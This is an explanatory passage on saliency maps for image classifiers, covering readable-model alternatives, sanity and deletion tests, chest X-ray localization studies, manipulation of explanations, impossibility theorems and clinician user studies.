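### What the alternatives require

Researchers had alternatives to heat maps. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) divides explanations into visual, text-based and example-based types, and treats networks designed to be explainable as a separate approach. Most alternatives give the user information that a heat map leaves out, but they need more preparation.

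| Explanation | What the user might get | What developers usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | "This is a woodpecker because it has a red spot on its crown" | Examples of written reasons, or a model that can already write |
| Similar examples | Other faces that the model classifies as angry | Training pictures that they may show to users |
| Counterfactual image | An X-ray altered until the network reports disease | A second network that generates realistic pictures |
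| Concepts | "Red traffic light" | A way to find the concepts and a person to name them |
| Readable model | How much a bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows | A new network trained for the task |

The woodpecker example, adapted from DARPA's slides, shows the advantage of words. A map could highlight the bird's head, but the viewer would have to guess whether the colour, the beak or the shape mattered. Explaining a decision by showing similar examples also leaves the viewer guessing, because two angry faces may resemble each other in their eyebrows or their lighting. A hospital might also be unable to show one patient's scans to another.

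Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a substitute for a counterfactual image that takes little computation. They reversed the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM, so the map highlights regions that count against an answer. In the earlier example of a wolf score that fell because of a dog collar, this map would highlight the corner containing the collar. It suggests what to remove from the picture, but doesn't show the altered picture or whether the network's answer would change.

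### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, thinks many researchers don't try to build them because they believe a readable model must be less accurate. DARPA's announcement of its programme contained a chart of this supposed trade-off, with deep learning at the accurate but hard-to-explain end. Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no scale on its axes. DARPA's later slides label the explainability axis "notional", so the agency wasn't claiming to have measured anything. But other researchers stated the trade-off as a general fact. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that it typically exists, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that using readable models means giving up flexibility, accuracy or efficiency.

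Rudin's own experience was different. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped the team far more than the choice of algorithm, because it let them find and correct errors in the data. She also describes a 2018 credit-scoring competition that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead, and Rudin reports that such models performed as well as the black boxes.

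Rudin suspects that there is often an accurate model that people can understand. Her reason is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If that set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains at least one understandable model, although finding it may take a lot of computation. This argument is plausible but unproven.

Rudin's criticism of saliency maps goes beyond the similarity between the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". She argues that because maps tend to highlight edges, the maps for every class could be identical even if the model were always wrong. This objection is weaker against some methods, such as Grad-CAM, which separated the cat from the dog in a photograph that contained both. But Rudin's photograph showed a husky and no flute, so a map of the evidence for a flute may have little to highlight except the husky.

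The best reply to Rudin is that most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age or number of past crimes. A judge can understand a rule about age, but nobody could make sense of one based on the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepts that limiting an image model to a few pixels would not make it readable, so her argument about images depends on whether researchers can build a different kind of network.

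### Networks that compare parts of pictures

Rudin describes one such network, which Chen, Li and colleagues designed to explain its answers the way a birdwatcher might. During training, it selects small parts of photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. When it classifies a new photograph, it finds the part that most resembles each prototype and calculates how similar they are. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

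Suppose a new bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 to a clay-coloured sparrow's head, and its throat has a similarity of 0.5 to that sparrow's throat. If the weights are 2 and 1, the score for that species is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. The user can see both pairs of pictures and how much each pair added to the score. The explanation is part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

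Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks the researchers built them from, but harder to train. She presents them as part of her own group's work, so this encouraging result comes from people who wanted the method to succeed.

The prototypes also leave part of the network unreadable. Ordinary layers still turn each part of the picture into the numbers that the network compares, so the user can't see why two parts count as similar. Two heads might match because of their stripes or because both photographs are slightly blurred. Rudin herself writes that one prototype "seems to" concern the bird's abdomen and leg. Her example also uses heat maps to show which part of the new photograph matched each prototype.

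B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, change how each unit calculates its response. In an ordinary network, a filter's response depends on the sizes of the weights and the input and on the cosine similarity between them. A B-cos unit raises the size of that cosine to a power, B, so weak matches count for much less. With B set to 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. Training therefore favours weights that closely match patterns in the images. For any one image, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the input values, so their contributions add up exactly to the score.

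Böhle and colleagues reported that B-cos versions of common networks were about as accurate as the originals on everyday photographs. The explanation is still a picture of which pixels contributed, and developers have to train the network in this form. The same inconvenience helped Grad-CAM replace CAM. Rudin adds that most researchers learn how to train deep networks but not how to build interpretable models, and that standard software offers little help.

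### Heat maps in current research

Heat maps remain the usual choice in medical imaging. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that Grad-CAM, LIME and similar methods were the most common. Of the 12 studies with detailed results in the review, eight used Grad-CAM or a closely related method. All eight reported accuracies above 93 per cent, mostly from tests on data similar to their training data. Fahad and colleagues rated the overall concern about all eight as high, often because the developers had not shown that the model worked at other hospitals.

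According to the review, radiologists or other experts had not evaluated most of the heat maps. In such studies, a map may be little more than decoration for a high test score. The review is weak evidence of how common heat maps are in medicine as a whole, because it is small and included only studies that addressed explanation, fairness, privacy or a related issue. Its published text also still contains a reminder to check the search records "before resubmission".

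Researchers also keep using older methods after better ones appear. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, calls Grad-CAM the "canonical baseline" and compares it with six other methods on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. Each method was used to find saints, angels and symbolic objects in paintings. Schneider counted a success when the area shared by the correct box and a box drawn from the map was at least 30 per cent of the area they covered together.

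Grad-CAM found the object 27 per cent of the time on one collection of paintings and 14 per cent on another, while a method designed for CLIP found it 52 and 29 per cent of the time. These tests measure whether a map finds the object, not whether it shows what CLIP used. Still, someone who uses Grad-CAM with CLIP out of habit may get a map that puts the object in the wrong place, with no sign of the error.

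### Models that write their reasons

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and can answer in sentences, are now the strongest competition for heat maps. They can describe the red spot on a woodpecker's crown or explain why a car is slowing down. Passengers can understand such a sentence without learning what the colours on a heat map mean.

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, present a driving model of this kind called XYZ-Drive. It takes a front-camera image, a map of the surrounding 25 metres and the next point on the route, and produces a steering command, a speed and a short written reason. They report that it completed 95 per cent of its test drives, compared with 80 per cent for an earlier system that two of them had helped develop.

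Patapati and colleagues argue that a heat map computed after a decision may not match the decision. They claim that mismatches can't occur in their model because it produces the action and the reason in the same run, but their design doesn't support this. One part of the model's output determines the steering and speed, and another part starts the sentence that gives the reason, so the two can still disagree. The training formula they give rewards the model for driving like an expert, driving smoothly and avoiding collisions, but not for giving a true explanation. A separate safety system can also override the driving command, in which case the sentence may describe something the car didn't do.

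They also did not test the written reasons. They measured successful drives, route length and collisions, and left out the part of the test collection that had explanations written by people. Their 16 variations of the model show which components helped it drive, but not whether its reasons were accurate.

Engineers could test a written reason in much the same way as a heat map. Suppose the car slows down and the model writes that a pedestrian is about to cross. The engineers could remove the pedestrian from the picture and run the model again. If the car still slowed just as much, the pedestrian probably didn't cause it to slow down, even if the sentence correctly described the street.

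## Whether a saliency map shows what the model used

Engineers can check a driving model's sentence about a pedestrian by removing the pedestrian from the picture and running the model again. A saliency map is harder to check because it gives a value to every pixel. A proper check would compare it with a true map of how much each pixel mattered to the network, and nobody has one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to produce true maps by generating pictures according to fixed rules. They could do this only for very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

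Many developers judged their saliency maps by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that none of the best-known methods up to SmoothGrad had a quantitative evaluation. This isn't quite right for Grad-CAM, which its inventors compared with occlusion, but it holds for most of the others. Mathematical guarantees don't establish that a map shows what the model used either. Tomsett and colleagues note that a useless map, one that gives every pixel the same value, satisfies several of the properties that researchers have proposed for a good explanation.

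Researchers have therefore tested maps indirectly, by scrambling the network's weights, deleting the highlighted pixels or comparing the map with regions that experts marked. Each test can reject a good map or accept a bad one.

### Scrambling what the network has learned

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this minimum requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

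The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. After each step, it computes a new map and compares it with the original. Replacing all of Inception v3's learned weights took 17 steps.

In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a second network of the same design until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing how pictures relate to their correct labels. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a map that stayed the same after the shuffling would explain nothing about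 the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. In the label test, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten 0, although the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

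Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero, meaning no agreement, almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which for a black baseline is just the pixel's value. Take four pixels from a white digit on a black background, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1:

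| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average gradient, scrambled network | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Map, scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The two maps differ in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. But if the software draws only the size of each value, both show a bright digit on a dark background, and a viewer could easily mistake the scrambled one for a real explanation.

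### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain a classification, but its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The outline of a bird includes its beak and wings, so a viewer who expects the network to have used the beak will readily accept a picture in which the beak is bright.

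The researchers traced this resemblance partly to the design of convolutional networks. They considered a network with one filter, three pixels wide and three high, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on:

∂(output) / ∂(pixel) = sum of the filter weights whose ReLU is on.

In an evenly lit area, neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Beside an edge, some are on and others off, so the derivative changes. With the vertical-edge filter described at the start, whose weights sum to zero, pixels in evenly lit areas get a derivative of exactly zero, and only pixels beside an edge can get a nonzero one. None of this requires training. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that a similar principle may hold in networks with many layers.

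### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A method can fail the weight test because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network's map may highlight it, and so would the correct map for a trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this could also affect ordinary photographs with one centred object.

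Researchers designed tasks in which a correct map had to differ between networks. In one task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five objects, which included the espresso. It was right about 77 per cent of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both objects for a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

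So guided backpropagation maps do sometimes depend on what the network has learned. But the evidence is mostly example maps that the researchers compared by eye, and for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map may still look the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They think the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both guided backpropagation and plain gradients pass their version.

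A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise does extremely well. The test often compares maps by SSIM, a measure of how alike two pictures are. If we leave out its terms for average brightness and its constants, SSIM for maps A and B is

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B)).

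Two identical maps score 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score about zero, which counts as the greatest possible sensitivity to the network. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they pass.

Binder and colleagues also object that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. The researchers' theorem applies to two groups of responses of the same size, one at least ten times as strong as the other, all multiplied by random weights. When both groups push a unit's output up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up more is only about 3 per cent. In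 networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, scrambling that layer may barely alter the class scores, in which case the map shouldn't be expected to change much.

They also found that deletion tests gave a different ranking. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding regions whose removal lowered the score. Most of the researchers had an interest in the outcome, because they had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that does poorly in the weight test and well in deletion tests. Their argument about noise doesn't depend on that interest. They conclude that the weight test can show whether a map responds to the network at all, but that a bigger response doesn't make one method better than another.

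Even that yes-or-no result can depend on the network and the pictures. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on networks that read chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps for the scrambled network resembled its original maps less than its maps for two random X-rays resembled each other.

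| Method | Photographs and digits (2018) | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, outlines did not | Failed | Failed |

Only Grad-CAM passed in every case, and in 2018 whether it passed depended on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

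Developers still use the weight test to support new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer whose maps changed a great deal when the researchers scrambled its weights. The paper says this suggests that the model uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would have changed as much.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

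Deletion tests keep the network and change the picture. Software removes the pixels with the highest values on the map, then the next highest, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. A common score for one picture is

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [F(original) − F(after k deletions)], summed over k = 1 to L.

F is the probability and L is the number of steps. Suppose the probability of "wolf" starts at 0.90. Three deletions guided by one map lower it to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, so the drops are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, and the score is 1.60 / 4 = 0.40. Deletions guided by another map lower it only to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, for a score of about 0.09. The pixels highlighted by the first map matter more, at least when the software removes them this way.

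The qualification is serious because, as with occlusion, the network has to classify unfamiliar pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training pictures, training a new network on the result and measuring how much accuracy fell. The new network had seen holes during training, so the holes alone should not confuse it. Many popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

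However, retraining produces a new network, which may use different evidence from the network the map was meant to explain. For example, a network might recognise wolves by snow on the left of the picture when snow on the right would work equally well. A faithful map would highlight the snow on the left. If the software deletes that snow from every picture, the new network learns to use the snow on the right and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a bad score. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, and Tomsett and colleagues point out that it can grade only a method as a whole, whereas a doctor needs to know about the particular map on the screen.

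Selvaraju and colleagues argued that Grad-CAM is faithful by comparing its maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering parts of the image. They found an average rank correlation of about 0.25, against about 0.17 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was closer, but 0.25 is weak agreement. Occlusion also has faults, so the disagreement doesn't show which map was wrong.

Tomsett and colleagues tested the deletion scores themselves. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 pictures, using one convolutional network that classified small photographs with 86 per cent accuracy. The gradient multiplied by the pixel value scored best when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored best when they used random colours.

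They then deleted the least important pixels first, so the probability should fall slowly if the map is good. This roughly reversed the ranking, and the edge detector came out among the best. It gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting over those with an average colour removes little that the network needs. A method that uses no information about the network can therefore do well on a test of faithfulness.

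The scores were even less consistent from one picture to the next. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods identically for every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest they found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which this version of the score had ranked low fairly consistently. A good average score for a method is therefore weak evidence about a particular map, though the researchers stress that testing one network can't show that deletion scores always behave this badly.

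A deletion score may also measure the wrong thing. Elisha and colleagues consider someone who asks why a network said "sports car" and not "convertible". Suppose that deleting a wheel lowers the probability of "sports car" from 0.60 to 0.40 and that of "convertible" from 0.30 to 0.10. The usual score counts the wheel as important, but the gap between the two classes is still 0.30, so the wheel was evidence for a car of either kind. In 2025 they proposed scores that track this gap as the software removes more of the picture. They report that their results followed the same trends whether they filled the deleted areas with black, blur or noise, a more encouraging finding than that of Tomsett and colleagues.

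### Finding the disease

Medical researchers often have something that looks like a true map, because a radiologist can mark where the disease is. Arun and colleagues compared maps from eight saliency methods with such markings on two public collections of chest X-rays. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the marked region) with recall (the share of the marked region that the map highlights).

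The study compared the saliency maps with a network trained specifically to find the diseased region, and with a single picture of where the disease usually appears. That picture was an average of the markings from other patients, and the study used it unchanged for everyone.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average picture for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
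| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by highlighting whole regions, located the disease better than the average picture, which is the same for every patient. The other seven methods did no better than that picture, and several did significantly worse. But XRAI failed the weight test on both collections, because its maps changed too little when the network's learned weights were randomized. SmoothGrad's maps located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

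The maps also varied between networks. When the researchers trained two networks of the same design to detect pneumothorax, the average SSIM between their maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. This variation doesn't necessarily make the maps unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. But a hospital can't assume that a map from one version of its software describes the next version.

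Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven methods with the regions radiologists had marked. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, appears to summarise the same work. Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small abnormalities with complicated shapes, as one would expect, because Grad-CAM's maps start as a coarse grid.

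Three-dimensional scans are even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none highlighted its core.

### A misplaced map may be right about a bad model

Location studies measure whether a map highlights the disease, but this shows what the network used only if the network relied on the disease itself, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. A network may detect pneumothorax from a chest drain, much of which may lie outside the region that a radiologist marks. It may also predict pneumonia from small lungs on an X-ray or signs of a portable machine, which suggest that the patient is in hospital and therefore more likely to have pneumonia. A faithful map would then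 score poorly for location. Ranking methods by location would favour a map that wrongly highlights the air around the lung over one that correctly highlights a drain.

Editing the X-ray can show whether the network or the map is at fault. If the predicted probability of pneumothorax drops sharply when someone removes the drain from the image, the network was relying on the drain and the map correctly showed this. If the probability hardly changes, the map probably misled the viewer. Arun and colleagues recommend that people who want to find the disease use a network trained to do so. This is good advice for locating a pneumothorax, but the outline comes from a separate model and doesn't explain why the original classifier gave its answer.

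### Changing the map without changing the answer

Saliency maps can also change when the network's answer doesn't. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs by amounts that people could hardly see. The network gave the same label as before, but the saliency map highlighted different parts of the picture. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose the new map in advance. In one example, they altered a photograph so that its map spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated, while the network's output stayed almost the same.

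This is possible because a score can be nearly flat overall and still have many small ripples. Take a network with one input and the score

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(200x).

The ripples never move the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative is 1 + 2 × cos(200x), which swings between 3 and −1. It is 3 at x = 0 and about −1 at x = 0.016, although the score rises by only about 0.015 between those points. Someone who can change the input by 0.016 can therefore reverse the explanation while barely changing the score.

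Dombrowski and colleagues relate the danger to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for a gradient map of a network with a single layer:

change in map ≤ largest curvature × (size of the weights)² × change in image.

In the example, the largest curvature is 400 and the single weight is 1, so a shift of 0.016 could change the derivative by at most about 6. The actual change was 4. If the network had less curvature, an attacker could change the derivative less with a shift of the same size.

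The derivative of −1 correctly describes the effect of a tiny change at that point, but people usually want to know whether a feature of the picture is important to the network's output.

An attacker can alter the network instead of the picture. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) adjusted trained weights so that the maps changed radically while accuracy stayed nearly the same, as they report in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. A company under investigation could in principle use this method to make a network that relies on side markers appear to rely on the lungs. An investigator who suspected this would have to test the network on edited X-rays rather than trust its maps.

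### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An honest developer with an unaltered picture faces a different limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model will behave when an input changes. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, so its values add up to the change in output from the baseline.
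- The method is linear, so if one model's output is the sum of two others', its map is the sum of their maps.
- The possible models are varied enough that behaviour close to the input can differ from behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition easily.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Completeness alone can be a problem. For example, three models with one input, x, could all output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level, the second rises steadily, and the third climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients must give x a value of 1 at x = 2 in every case, because that is the whole change in output. But if each model continues as before, raising x slightly above 2 would leave the first model's output unchanged, increase the second's and decrease the third's, so a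 user can't predict the effect from the value of 1.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, whose values don't have to add up to the change in output. At x = 2, the gradients of the three models are 0, 0.5 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a small change. They would predict the effect of a large change poorly, because the first model is saturated there.

"Can do no better than guessing" also describes what may happen across a varied set of models. The Integrated Gradients map for a particular trained network may be informative, but the user can't tell from the map whether it is. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped side markers between X-rays.

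### Training networks to have steadier maps

If curvature makes maps unstable, developers might train networks with less of it. Bhusal and colleagues started with adversarial training, an existing defense against attacks. For each training picture, software searches for a tiny change that raises the loss as much as possible, and the network then learns from the changed picture. They added a step that blurs the feature maps after an early block of layers and adds the blurred maps to the originals, to damp small, rapid variations in the gradient.

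Maps from these networks concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to a picture. However, the networks were less accurate. ImageNette is a set of photographs in ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNette | Instability of gradient maps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 |
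| Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 |

The instability score compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores, so it is high when the map changes much more than the scores do. Adversarial training raised the instability score. Blurring reversed most of that increase but left the score slightly higher than with ordinary training. Two other smoothing filters lowered it to about 2.5 on ImageNette, below ordinary training, but neither filter beat ordinary training for both gradient and Integrated Gradients maps on the other two datasets.

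On a deletion test, gradient maps from the blurred network scored 0.19 on ImageNette, against 0.13 for the ordinary network, so the steadier maps seem no less faithful to their own network. But the researchers computed these scores only on pictures that all three networks classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes a developer would most want to understand. Steadier maps of the blurred network, which gets a third of the pictures wrong, also do not show why the ordinary network called a husky a wolf.

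## What people do when they are shown a saliency map

A saliency map can be faithful to its network and still lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. An unfaithful explanation can also help people make better decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Tests on networks therefore can't show whether saliency maps are useful, so researchers have to study what people do with the maps.

User studies of saliency maps often merge four outcomes: whether people like the map, whether it makes them trust the model, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they make correct decisions. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

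### What physicians think of heat maps

Physicians want explanations, but many are unimpressed by heat maps. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, including about five medical students. Of these, 88 per cent agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. The participants then rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings.

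| | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the disease | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heat map scored lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness, and the difference in speed was statistically significant. Participants preferred a box around the disease with a written report, which resembles what a radiologist would give them. But the box doesn't show what the network used, so participants may have been rating how conveniently the diagnosis was presented more than how well it was explained.

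Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were false, and 50 per cent of participants trusted the false ones. Even with the box and report, the most popular explanation, 32 per cent of the participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20 per cent were partly wrong. Participants made the most wrong diagnoses with the heat map, but the survey paired each kind of explanation with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so one difficult X-ray could account for that.

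Surgeons were also lukewarm about saliency maps. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines anatomical structures in video of pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw one still picture with five kinds of added information. The saliency map got the lowest average rating, 3.62 out of 5, and they didn't rank it significantly above the outlines alone. They gave the highest rating, 4.18, to a certainty map, which uses colour to show the model's confidence in each part of an outline.

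The surgeons found the saliency map fairly satisfying (3.91) but less useful for their work or teaching (3.38). One pointed out that it shows where the model is looking but not how confident it is. Others complained that it highlighted obvious boundaries instead of the most dangerous areas. But Khan and colleagues had drawn the displays with graphics software to illustrate the ideas, so a computed map might have highlighted different areas.

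Other physicians have been more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. People may rate a heat map higher when they aren't shown a better alternative.

### Trust that follows agreement

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied trust among 12 reporting radiographers, who have extra training to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands or shoulders and marked any abnormality. They then saw a Grad-CAM map for each picture, followed by the network's answer of "pathology" or "no pathology".

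When the radiographers had found an abnormality, they agreed completely with the map about its location in 22.2 per cent of cases and disagreed completely in 45.8 per cent. Yet their majority opinion matched the network's answer for 26 of the study's 30 sets of X-rays.

The radiographers' trust in the network was more closely correlated with their agreement with the heat map than with their agreement with the network's answer (rank correlations of about 0.58 and 0.37). A radiographer might therefore distrust a correct diagnosis because the map highlights the wrong part of a bone. Agreement is also a poor basis for trust because a radiographer who has missed a fracture will disagree with a network that has found it, which is when the network could help most.

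The 12 radiographers said they would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 cases and might change it in another 35. So their trust in the network had little effect on what they said they would do.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of various kinds of explanation. Clinicians' trust rose in five studies, didn't change significantly in three and gave mixed results in two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

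Higher trust can also be harmful. In one of the ten studies, Naiseh and colleagues found that 41 medical practitioners were more willing to accept a chemotherapy recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them recognise incorrect recommendations. These explanations were about patient data rather than images, so heat maps might have had a different effect.

### Predicting what a network will do

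Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested 64 people with technical backgrounds this way in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). For each of 14 new pictures, participants predicted whether a network would recognise a particular animal, a cat in seven and a horse in the other seven.

To help the participants, the researchers showed them 12 similar pictures each time, along with the network's answer for each. The network had been right about six and wrong about six. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these pictures, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.

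Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers, while those who didn't see them predicted 55.1 per cent. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and came to less than one extra picture out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, wrongly in four of them, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Participants didn't know these proportions, but their lower scores show how little the maps had taught them about the network.

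Participants were much better at predicting the network's successes than its failures. They predicted 79.4 per cent of the cases in which it correctly recognised the animal. Even with maps, they predicted only 43.8 per cent of the cases in which it missed an animal and 49.2 per cent of those in which it reported one that wasn't there. The researchers warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about each kind of error, partly because it left out pictures in which the network correctly reported no animal. Overall, participants expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent.

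The maps did affect what participants noticed. Those who saw them wrote more about legs, tails and outlines and less about background and colour. This could be a disadvantage if a network misses a horse because the whole picture is too dark. The maps for missed animals showed very little, so participants couldn't use them to work out what had gone wrong. A map for a missed tumour might also show very little.

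### Telling right answers from wrong ones

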